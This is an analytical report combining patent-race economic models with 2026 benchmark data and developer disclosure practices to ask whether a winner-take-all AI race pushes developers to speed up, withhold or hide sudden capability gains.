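# Whether racing leads AI developers to speed up, delay or hide sudden capability gains

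## What a sudden capability gain is, and the choices it gives a developer

A sudden capability gain, or jump, is an advance in artificial intelligence that lies well above the recent trend and puts one developer ahead of what its rivals expected. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Economists would call this competition winner-take-all if the first company to reach some decisive level of ability took most or all of the reward. A developer that believed this was the case, and found itself suddenly ahead, might hurry to turn its advance into victory and also keep quiet about it so that its rivals didn't hurry too. Economic theory, the history of earlier races and the record of the AI companies themselves can help show whether a race really pushes developers to do both.

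### Scores, general capability and leads

A sudden jump can occur in the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), in general capability across many kinds of task, or in a developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to match its best system. These often change separately.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but declined to call it a human-level general intelligence.

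The picture is much calmer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains it, finds that the best score has climbed in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Epoch also draws a band around the line in which nine out of ten new record-setting models should fall. That band offers a workable test of "well above the trend": in April 2026 its upper edge lay about 4.6 points above the line, or some four months of ordinary progress. All thirteen record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026 fall inside the band. (Epoch fitted the band to those same models, so it was never likely to exclude many of them.)

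Epoch's data predate Astra, so the cleanest comparison is between two models that came out two weeks apart in July 2026 and have scores on both measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 161.1 on the ECI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and 161.6. Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score was nearly four times Sol's, but its ECI score was only half a point higher, far less than the margin of error.

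A benchmark score can jump even when the model stays the same. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness (a harness is the software that feeds a model its task and manages its notes). In a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a gain of this kind for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison at Astra's launch, 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, mixed the two harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims to have reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, but nobody seems to have verified this. If the result holds up, a rival's model could already do most of what made Astra look so far ahead, and the gap in scores is weak evidence of OpenAI's lead.

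Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 without a general release, is a harder case. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic called it "a significant step-up over previous frontier models" on capabilities relevant to autonomy and AI research. The company had also built its own version of Epoch's index, mostly from internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its own record-setting models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The highest ratio came from the latest breakpoint, where the second slope depends on a single step from one model to the next. Anthropic warned that the error bars on Mythos Preview were large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at that level. In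 a later account, it put the model about 5.8 points above the line through its predecessors. That line rose about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals roughly five months of progress.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), objected that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam; Epoch's own table has no score for the model. Marcus and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, whereas the ECI trend follows the best model from any company. Anthropic may have started slightly behind that trend. In February it released Claude Opus 4.6, with an ECI of 155.0, on the same day that OpenAI released a model that scored 156.2. When a company starts behind, part of its jump only closes the gap with the leader. Mythos Preview was probably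 a jump compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but it is unproven that it was one for the field as a whole.

The jump may also have been the visible part of an acceleration. A jump is a one-off departure from the trend line, while an acceleration is a change in the line's slope, and a few data points will often fit either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the data include every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's data included models that Anthropic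 had not released. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, a reading that fails once the unreleased models are included.

So the size of a surprise depends on what rivals can see. One of those unreleased models finished training in July, but the public first heard of it in November. The deployment lag is the time between a capability existing inside a company and outsiders being able to observe it. During that time, a developer can know about its own sudden gain when nobody else does.

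### Speed, release and disclosure

A developer in that position has three decisions to make: how fast to develop the next system, when to release this one, and what to tell others. On speed, the extremes are racing, which means developing at the highest speed available, and pacing, which means deliberately going slower than one could so that safety work can keep up. None of these choices settles the others. Imagine a company whose new model does in a day what its best engineers do in a month. It could do any of the following:

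- Put the model to work on its own research, double the team building the successor, and tell nobody. This is racing in secret.
- Announce the model, publish its scores, and keep it off the market because it is too good at breaking into computers. Work on the successor may carry on at full speed all the while.
- Sell the model to everyone from the first day and publish nothing about how it came to be so good.
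- Stop training for three months to run safety tests, and keep quiet about the reason, since the explanation would tell rivals that it has something worth stopping for.

A cautious developer can have as much to hide as a reckless one, but the last case is easy to overlook because people tend to associate slowing down with openness.

The cases also involve different kinds of secrecy. Concealment means keeping others from knowing that a capability exists. Withholding means not releasing a system whose existence and abilities are known. Method secrecy means letting a capability be known while hiding how the developer achieved it. Withholding is hardly secrecy in the ordinary sense, and a developer that withholds a system can still use it inside the company to speed up its own work, which is called internal deployment.

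Anthropic has openly practised method secrecy. In its system card for Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as "research-sensitive", although some external reviewers learned more. It withheld more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was withheld because it was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions are poor evidence of motive, because a company that cared only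 about winning would have removed much the same material as one that cared only about safety.

It can be unclear whether a developer is concealing a gain. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders knew that Anthropic was speeding up, but not by how much.

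### The argument for racing in secret

The case for expecting a leader to race and hide has four premises:

1. A jump can win a large and lasting prize.
2. Rivals who learn of the jump will respond in ways that hurt the leader.
3. The leader can keep the jump secret.
4. Secrecy costs the leader less than it gains.

Therefore the leader accelerates and hides.

In this report, a developer "hides" a capability gain when it conceals the gain itself. Keeping only the method secret sacrifices much less, since the developer can still sell a product and take credit for it without explaining how it works. A company might also guard its methods even if it expected no decisive prize, so examples of this are weak evidence that racing leads developers to hide gains.

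A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *V* be the value of finishing first, *p* the leader's chance of doing so if rivals stay ignorant, and *r* its chance if they know. Let *q* be the chance that the secret holds, and *C* the cost of keeping it. If a leak leaves the leader no worse off than an announcement would have, hiding pays when

*q* × (*p* − *r*) × *V* > *C*.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, the leader's chance of winning it rises from 50% to 60% if rivals don't know about the gain, and the leader has a 50% chance of keeping the gain secret. Hiding it is then worth $5 billion on average. If hiding it also means giving up $8 billion in sales, the leader should announce it, even though the prize is large and the rivals' response would lower its chance of winning.

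The first premise fails if *V* is small or the leader cannot keep it. Rivals might catch up within months, or customers might split their spending among several good systems. The premise also fails when only a score jumps. A gain that comes from two settings in a harness gives the leader no lasting advantage, because anyone can change those settings.

The second premise is false only if *r* is at least as high as *p*. Rivals who are already working as hard as they can cannot respond to bad news by working harder. Others might give up when they learn how far behind they are, in which case the leader does better to announce the gain early and prominently. Economists call this preemption, which means acting early to deny a rival the reward or make it give up. The premise is most plausible where the news helps rivals, for instance by showing them that an approach works. Such help is called a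 spillover, and keeping the method secret may block much of it without concealing the capability.

Whether a developer can keep a capability gain secret depends on how many people must know about it and how much evidence they leave for others to notice. Employees change jobs, and many people see a model that is widely used inside the company. Outside evaluators may have a right to publish. The Anthropic case is mixed evidence on whether such secrets hold. The company's public account fell short of the internal facts in August, but METR had reported this publicly by early November. A head start of about three months might be decisive or worthless, depending on how fast the leader can use it.

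The fourth premise can fail even when the other three hold. A hidden system brings in no outside revenue and does not impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the same month METR's report came out. The arithmetic above also leaves out a possible penalty for being caught. Regulators and partners who discover a hidden system may stop believing the developer's other statements. But a developer loses less by hiding a new system if it can use that system internally to build the next one.

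Even if all four premises are true, they give more reason to expect the leader to hide the jump than to speed up. Speeding up makes sense only if it also raises the leader's chance of winning enough to justify the added expense and danger, and none of the premises guarantees that. A developer two years ahead, for example, could slow down and still finish first. Hiding the jump successfully also reduces the leader's need to race, because rivals who don't know about it have no new reason to hurry.

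## How a prize for finishing first changes the pace of research

Economists call it a patent race when several firms work towards the same invention and the first to succeed takes the reward. The theory dates from the late 1970s. Economists used the earliest models to study how hard each firm will work, and later ones to study what happens when one firm pulls ahead, as an AI developer does after a sudden capability gain.

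### The basic patent race

In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled research spending as raising a firm's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year succeeds after two years on average. When several firms work independently, their hazard rates add up, and each firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the total. If one firm has a hazard rate of 0.6 a year and its rival 0.2, the faster firm wins three times out of four, and the average wait for a winner is 15 months.

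In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. In the model in Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, they instead pay as they go, until any firm succeeds. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a model similar to Loury's. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, counts these three models as the earliest and most influential of their kind.

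In Lee and Wilde's version, leaving aside any start-up cost, a firm's expected profit is

(*V* × *h* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*),

where *V* is the prize, *h* the firm's own hazard rate, *x* its yearly running cost, *a* the combined hazard rate of its rivals and *r* the discount rate (the yearly rate at which future money loses value). The top line is what the firm earns on average per year of racing. Dividing by the bottom line turns this into a total: the sooner the race is likely to end, whoever wins it, the fewer such years there will be.

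Take a prize of 100, a discount rate of 0.1 and a running cost of 50*h*², so that doubling the success rate quadruples the bill. A firm does best to raise *h* until a little more speed costs as much as it brings in. For a firm alone, that condition works out as 5*h*² + *h* − 1 = 0. For each of two rivals it is 15*h*² − 9*h* − 1 = 0, and for two firms that maximise their joint profit it is 10*h*² + *h* − 1 = 0. The solutions are:

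| | Yearly success rate of each firm | Average wait for a winner | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 64 |
| Two rivals | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 61 |
| Two firms maximising joint profit | 0.27 | 1.9 years | 73 |

A firm with a rival works almost twice as fast as a lone firm because it has more to lose by waiting. A lone firm that fails this month can still win next month, so its position is already worth 64 and success would add only 36. A rival's position is worth just 30 because the other firm may finish first at any moment, so success would add 70. One of the two rivals finishes more than a year sooner than the cooperating firms do, but together the rivals spend over six times as much per year and earn less profit.

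A larger prize speeds up rivals more than a firm working alone. If the prize doubles to 200, the lone firm raises its rate by half, to 0.54, while each rival nearly doubles its rate, to 1.36.

How the prize is divided matters just as much. If the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, instead of 100 and nothing, each rival's rate falls from 0.70 to 0.34. At a split of about 64 to 36, the rivals go no faster than if they were cooperating. Even a moderate consolation prize removes most of the extra speed that rivalry causes in the model, so the effect of racing on AI developers depends heavily on whether AI is winner-take-all or a market in which the best product earns more.

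In these models, the effect of a third competitor depends on when firms pay for their research. With a running cost, each firm's rate rises from 0.70 to 0.81. If the firms instead pay the same 50*h*² once, at the start, each firm's rate falls from 0.50 to 0.46, because a third competitor makes each firm less likely to win and the losers can't recover what they spent. AI developers face both kinds of cost. A data centre is mostly an up-front commitment, while spending on salaries and electricity stops when the work does. The first success comes sooner with three firms in either case, because even when each firm slows slightly, three have a higher combined rate than two.

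### What a jump does to both sides

In these models, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending, so a laboratory with ten years of work behind it has no better chance tomorrow than one that opened this morning and is spending the same amount. No firm can be ahead, and Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, pointed out that such a contest is not really a race. A model can show the effect of a sudden gain only if progress accumulates.

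*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) splits the work in Lee and Wilde's model into two equally difficult stages. A firm must finish the first before starting the second, and each firm knows immediately when the other has finished the first. With the same prize, discount rate and running cost as above, both firms begin at a success rate of 0.35. When one completes the first stage, it speeds up to 0.47 and its rival slows to 0.25. If the rival catches up, both speed up to 0.70. Completing the first stage raises the value of the leader's position from 18 to 53 and cuts the follower's to about 5, though the follower still wins about one race in six.

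Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower draws level. A firm that takes the lead typically speeds up and its rival typically slows down, but neither is certain. The new leader is nearer the prize, so it loses more by delaying, which pushes it to speed up. But if its rival slows down or quits, the leader also faces less competition, and in some of their simulations, where extra speed was inexpensive, it slowed down. No firm in the simulations worked harder after falling behind, though Grossman and Shapiro constructed a special case, with only two possible speeds, in which one would.

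The follower in the example never quits, because running a laboratory slowly costs it almost nothing. If keeping the laboratory open costs a fixed 5 a year, the follower gives up as soon as it falls behind. The leader's pace then barely changes, from 0.45 to 0.46, because the two forces almost cancel out. But if the prize is 200, the follower stays in the race even with this fixed cost. A larger prize therefore makes a follower less likely to quit, so people who expect an enormous prize for AI have less reason to expect everyone except the leader to give up early.

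Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even a very small lead can end a race. In their simplest model, research is profitable for one firm but not for two, and a firm's chance of success grows with its experience. The follower cannot work faster to catch up. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower quits at the outset, even if it started only a day late and had nearly as good a chance of making the discovery.

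The result no longer holds if the follower has a way to get in front. It might have a lucky breakthrough, as in a race with stages, or catch up before the leader notices. In another of the paper's models, each firm can take one step per period or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. Suppose the prize is 100, a single step costs 10 and a sprint costs 22, and the leader has two steps left while the follower has three. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the leader would waste money by sprinting. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader takes a single step about 79% of the time, and the follower quits about 97% of the time and otherwise sprints.

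In this model, a leader that is two or more steps ahead can relax completely. The follower couldn't close the gap even by speeding up unseen, so it quits, and the leader finishes at the slower, cheaper pace. The lead required depends on how quickly firms learn of each other's progress. If they learn twice as quickly, half the lead is enough. Hidden progress helps the follower and hurts the leader.

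Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion for a race in which luck plays no part. The eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. A firm can be the effective leader even when it is further from the finish than its rival, if it values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. Vickers also describes a variant in which one player mainly wants to stop the other from winning, and finds that this motive gives that player an advantage. A developer convinced that a rival's victory would be a disaster is in much the same position.

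*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added luck to the race, and the follower no longer had to quit. The leader still tried harder, and effort rose as the gap closed. In a related model in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war, and both sides ease off sharply once a lead opens. Laboratory evidence is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players tried hardest and followers least, but an earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close.

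In these models, a firm chooses how much research to do but not how risky that research is, while a real follower can choose both. Suppose a company is six months behind and can pick either a safe project certain to gain it three months or a long shot with a one-in-four chance of gaining it twelve. Both gain three months on average, but only the long shot can put the company in front, so the company should choose it if second place is worth nothing. A leader with the same two projects would usually prefer the safe one. A follower may therefore react to a jump by changing what it works on, without visibly changing its budget.

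In the two-stage example, a follower that learns of the leader's jump slows down. This counts against the second premise of the argument for racing in secret, that rivals who learn of a jump will respond in ways that hurt the leader. The follower hurts the leader only if it catches up, which cuts the value of the leader's position from 53 to 30. On this account, a leader should worry much more about a rival copying its method than about a rival knowing its score.

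### How long AI leads have lasted

A jump in capability can win a lasting prize only if the developer can keep its lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's figures on how long each model has held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 held it for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. First place then changed hands 17 times up to June 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

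A seven-week lead is also small in terms of capability. At 14 points a year, the index rises about 1.9 points in that time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point rise roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that relationship still holds, a model seven weeks ahead has a time horizon about 30% longer.

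The figure is rough, though, and the errors don't all go the same way. It tracks models, so a company that beats its own record counts as having been overtaken. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 held the record among reasoning models from September 2024 to the end of March 2025, so the company's lead on that measure lasted more than six months. But some of the leads may not have been real. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. That range covers nearly three months of progress, so two models that swap places within it may effectively be tied. Release dates can also mislead, because a company can hold back a better model until a rival's release makes it worth showing.

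Developers with smaller budgets than the leaders aren't far behind either. Epoch estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models.

The pattern could be changing. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November 2026. That is about 12 points above Claude Opus 5's score in July, or more than ten months of progress at the earlier rate. Other models came out in between, and Epoch's periodic recalculations can move older scores by a few points, so this gap doesn't measure Anthropic's lead, and it is too early to say how long that lead will last.

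Seventeen changes of leader fit the races in which followers can leapfrog the leader much better than those in which a small lead makes rivals quit. They also mean that most recent leads can't have been worth very much on their own. Suppose that having the best model brings a company an extra $20 billion a year in profit. If the lead lasts seven weeks, it is worth about $2.7 billion. If it lasts forever, it is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 10%. A developer that has just made a jump is in a winner-take-all race only if it has reason to expect its lead to be permanent.

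### Whether the winner would take all

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described several possible advantages of finishing first in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A leader can protect its technology with patents or secrecy. Customers may find it costly to switch. If chips, data or skilled researchers become scarce, the leader can secure them before anyone else. They thought these advantages would be especially large after a sudden gain in capability, and larger still if latecomers were slow to catch up. A leader could also become impossible to catch if its system sped up further AI research.

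But Askell and colleagues warned that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI. A latecomer can use the leader's research and see what customers want before committing, and it may face clearer regulation. They noted that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and they presented their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic case.

When copying is cheap enough, companies may prefer to let someone else go first. An economic model by Billette de Villemeur and co-authors finds that innovation can turn into a waiting game when demand is growing fast and is hard to predict. In steadier markets, a high enough cost of imitation can start a race to be first, possibly a winner-take-all one. Demand for AI has grown fast and imitation has been quick, which would favour waiting under this model. AI developers have not waited for each other, so either copying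 is harder than it looks or they expect a benefit from being first that the model leaves out.

AI could also be a perpetual race, Askell and colleagues suggested, in which companies compete to stay ahead but no one ever finishes. A company in such a race still has a reason to hurry, particularly when the gap is small, but it can survive losing one round. Askell and colleagues cited work suggesting that perpetual races tend to leave one firm in permanent control. In that case there would still be a large prize, although no single release would decide who won it. They also observed that the front-runner gains less from giving up safety for speed as its lead grows.

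Vickers studied a sequence of patent races in which each race changes the firms' positions for the next. When competition for customers is fierce, one firm can become more and more dominant, whereas under milder competition the lead can keep changing hands. This is because when nearly all customers choose the best product, even a small advantage captures most of the profit, so the leader has a lot to lose. When several firms can make a reasonable profit side by side, the follower may gain more by overtaking than the leader would by moving further ahead. For AI, this means customers' behaviour matters at least as much as models' scores. If customers move all their spending whenever a better model appears, one company could end up dominating the market, even though the lead has changed hands many times so far.

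Vickers also reviews a dispute over whether an established monopolist would outspend a newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that it would, because it has a whole monopoly to lose, while the newcomer can hope for only part of the market. Jennifer Reinganum replied that uncertainty about when the next invention will arrive could reverse the result, because the monopolist keeps earning in the meantime and its own success would partly replace profits it already has. Vickers adds that when there are several established firms, each would like the others to pay for keeping newcomers out. As long as AI has a handful of leading companies, they could all underinvest in defending their position for this reason.

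*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to apply this theory to AI. In its model, companies that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but all of them share a risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. The same progress takes 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power each company may devote to research. Adding companies makes each one race harder, as in Lee and Wilde's model, provided that the number of companies doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given pace.

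Gan finds that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the incentive to race in this scenario. But he assumed the size of the prize and the companies' speed, then adjusted how strongly the prize depends on arrival dates until racing at that speed made sense for them. The finding therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that pace. It isn't independent evidence that AI has a winner-take-all prize, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates. His result on openness is more useful here. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear, so the prize for being first depends partly on how well a company can keep its methods secret.

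No lead since GPT-4's has lasted long enough to shut out rivals. This is evidence against a winner-take-all prize for each new model, but weaker evidence against one at some later stage. A company could accept it and still believe that the next lead, or the one after, will be permanent. In the patent-race models, firms respond to the prize they expect. Companies have the strongest incentive to go as fast as they can when they are only weeks apart and expect the final lead to decide everything, even if they turn out to be wrong.

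## When a competitor gains by hiding an early breakthrough

In most models of patent races, each firm can see how far its rivals have got. In practice, a firm that makes an early breakthrough can often choose whether to tell anyone. It should announce the breakthrough if the news would make a rival give up, but has a reason to hide it if the rival would copy it or try harder.

### Rivals that might give up

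Revealing a lead can make followers quit, but it may also teach them something. Gill (2004) modelled this trade-off in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*. In the model, two firms have started similar projects, and the leader already has an intermediate result while the follower is still waiting for its own. Each firm then decides whether to pay to develop a finished product. If the leader discloses its result, the follower learns that the leader means to continue, but a follower with a worse result can use the disclosure to improve it.

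Suppose development costs 0.6, a finished product is worth on average halfway between the firm's intermediate result and 1, and competition reduces that value by 30%. A follower that thinks the leader has dropped out continues if its own intermediate result is above 0.2, which happens 80% of the time. If it knows the leader is continuing, it needs at least 0.71, which happens 29% of the time.

Suppose the leader's silence leaves the follower 90% sure that the leader is continuing. The follower will then continue 36% of the time. A leader with a middling result of 0.5 should disclose it. Disclosure makes the follower certain that the leader is continuing, which lowers that figure to 29%, and the result is too poor to help a weak follower reach the 0.71 it needs to continue. A leader with a result of 0.9 should keep quiet. If disclosure lets the follower close half the gap between their results,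 a follower that starts at 0.53 can reach 0.71, so the overall chance that the follower continues rises to 47%.

Gill found that when competition is weak and development costs are moderate, leaders disclose promising results but may hide very good ones, unless disclosure would reveal little to rivals. He notes that Anton and Yao, whose work includes *Little Patents and Big Secrets*, reached a similar conclusion about finished inventions. In their models, a patent shows a firm's strength but also helps its rivals compete, so a firm with a very large invention may rely mainly on secrecy. AI developers may therefore have more reason to hide a big jump in capability than a small one, even though the big jump would look more intimidating.

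In Gill's model, when development is cheap and competition is not too strong, news of a lead can't deter the follower, so the leader stays silent. When development is expensive, disclosure always deters the follower. With strong competition and moderate costs, the follower takes silence to mean that the leader is continuing, so the leader gains nothing by confirming it. The leading AI developers may be in a similar position. If each already assumes that the others are continuing, they learn little about anyone's commitment from an announcement.

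### Rivals that would copy

In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2018) studied a race in which a rival might copy a breakthrough if it heard about it, or quit if it didn't. Two firms start level and must complete two stages. The assumptions are:

- The first stage may be impossible. If it is possible, each firm solves it at a rate *H* per year. Both start with the same estimate of the odds and revise it as time passes.
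- Work on the first stage has a constant yearly cost. Work on the second is free, and each firm solves it at a rate *μ*.
- A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution or hide it. Disclosure earns a reward *p*₁ but gives the rival the whole solution, so both can start on the second stage. If the rival had secretly solved the first stage too, they split *p*₁.
- The first firm to solve the second stage wins a final prize *p*₂.
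- A firm can quit at any time but can't return, and its rival doesn't see it leave.

Song and Zhao showed that there is only one equilibrium in which both firms follow the same strategy. In that equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, hides a later one, and quits if it has had no success by a certain date.

A firm that has tried for long enough without success concludes that the first stage is probably impossible and quits. If its rival solves the stage shortly before then, disclosing the success would keep the firm in the race, so the rival hides it and waits for the firm to quit. Early in the race, the firm won't quit for a long time and may well find the solution itself, so the rival does better to disclose at once and secure the first reward.

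In Song and Zhao's numerical example, *H* is 1, *μ* is 0.5 and the firms start 80% sure that the first stage is possible. If research is expensive, a firm discloses any success in the first five weeks, hides one that comes in the next ten, and quits if it has had no success by then. If research costs a quarter as much, the firm discloses for 16 months before the hiding period begins. That period still lasts ten weeks, because its length in this model depends only on the two rewards and the two success rates.

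Hidden successes also affect how long firms keep trying. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival has failed or is already working on the second stage. When research is expensive, firms quit early for fear that they have already lost, and two firms together spend 15% less time on an unsolved first stage than a single firm would. When research is cheap, they spend about 3% more, because a rival's silence is then weaker evidence that the problem is impossible.

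#### A rule for when to hide

The decision is simpler if the rival has not yet succeeded and will never quit. A firm that discloses gets *p*₁ and an even chance of *p*₂. If it hides its success, one of two things happens first:

- It finishes the second stage, at rate *μ*, and collects both rewards. It is better off than if it had disclosed, by half of *p*₂.
- The rival solves the first stage, at rate *H*. The two firms are now level and can each expect half of everything, so the firm is worse off by half of *p*₁.

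So hiding pays if

*p*₂ × *μ* > *p*₁ × *H*.

Song and Zhao assumed the opposite, that *p*₁*H* exceeds *p*₂*μ*, because otherwise no firm would ever disclose. In their numerical example, the final prize is a fifth of the first reward. People who describe AI as a winner-take-all race usually imagine a final prize much larger than any earlier reward, a case Song and Zhao left out.

Suppose instead that *p*₁ is 20, *p*₂ is 100 and *μ* is 0.5, so the second stage takes two years on average. Disclosing is worth 20 plus half of 100, or 70. Hiding is worth

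(*p*₁ + *p*₂) × (*H*/2 + *μ*) / (*H* + *μ*).

If the rival needs a year on average to catch up, *H* is 1 and hiding is worth 80. If it needs only three months, *H* is 4 and hiding is worth about 67, so the firm should disclose. Hiding and disclosing are worth the same when *H* is 2.5, which means the rival needs just under five months on average.

The rule leaves out the possibility that the rival quits. With *H* at 4, hiding becomes the better choice again if the rival will quit within about seven months. The rule also assumes that a firm can still claim half the first reward after its rival catches up. A patent court might award that, but newspapers and investors may give all the credit to whoever announces first. In that case, hiding is the better choice only if *p*₂*μ* is more than twice *p*₁*H*. Leaks, the cost of the second stage and additional rivals would also affect the calculation.

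The model's most important assumption for AI is that disclosure reveals the whole solution, but a developer can announce what a system does and keep the method secret. The last two columns of the table extend the model to this case. In one, the announcement doesn't help the rival, and in the other it doubles the rival's rate of catching up.

| Rival's average time to catch up unaided | Hide the breakthrough | Disclose everything | Announce, keep the method secret | Same, but the news doubles the rival's rate |
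|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 70 | 87 | 80 |
| 5 months | 70 | 70 | 78 | 75 |
| 3 months | 67 | 70 | 76 | 73 |

Announcing the result while hiding the method does at least as well as complete secrecy in every row. With a rival a year behind, complete secrecy does better only if the news would more than double the rival's rate.

#### How the news alone can help

News of a success can help a rival even if it contains no technical detail. Song and Zhao credit a 1991 paper by Choi with first studying research races in which firms don't know how hard the first stage is. In Choi's model, one firm's success always helps the other, because it suggests that the problem is easier than it might have been. Firms in the model can't hide a success, so it can't be used to study whether they should.

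Suppose a rival initially thinks a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and would take a year on average to solve if it is. After a year of failure, the rival should lower its estimate of that chance to 27%. If it then learns that someone else has succeeded, it should raise the estimate to 100%.

This proof that the breakthrough is possible doesn't make the problem any easier, so it doesn't help a rival that would have kept working at the same pace anyway. But a rival that spends in proportion to how likely it thinks success is would almost quadruple its budget, and one that was about to quit would continue.

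### Rivals that would try harder or change course

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies announcements that reveal no technical secrets. He gives the example of SpaceX, whose launches show what its rockets can do without showing how they work. His model is a two-stage race like Grossman and Shapiro's, except that neither firm can see whether the other has completed the first stage.

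When a firm reveals that it has completed the first stage, a rival that hasn't done so reduces its effort, while a rival that has also completed it learns that the race is close and works harder. In the earlier example of Grossman and Shapiro's race, a rival's success rate drops by 0.10 when it learns that it is behind, and rises by 0.23 when it learns that it is level rather than ahead. The news therefore lowers the rival's expected success rate only if there is at least a 70% chance that the rival is still behind. The leader should want a higher chance than that before revealing its progress, because extra effort from a rival one step from the finish can do it more harm.

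Another disadvantage of revealing is that once one firm has revealed its success, the other will never reveal its own. The first firm then has to guess whether the race is close, while its rival knows.

Kocourek weighed these effects numerically and found that firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only if research is so difficult that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they never reveal it. If the difficulty is in between, each firm holds out, hoping the other will reveal first. By this reasoning, AI developers that usually catch up with each other within weeks should keep breakthroughs secret, at least if discouraging rivals is their only reason to announce.

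Hidden progress also affects speed. In the version of Kocourek's race where firms can't reveal anything, a firm still working on the first stage slows down as it grows more convinced that it is behind. A firm that has completed the first stage speeds up at once and keeps accelerating until someone wins, because it is increasingly likely that its rival has completed that stage too. So a firm can accelerate in secret even when it is the only one in front, because it can't be sure that it is.

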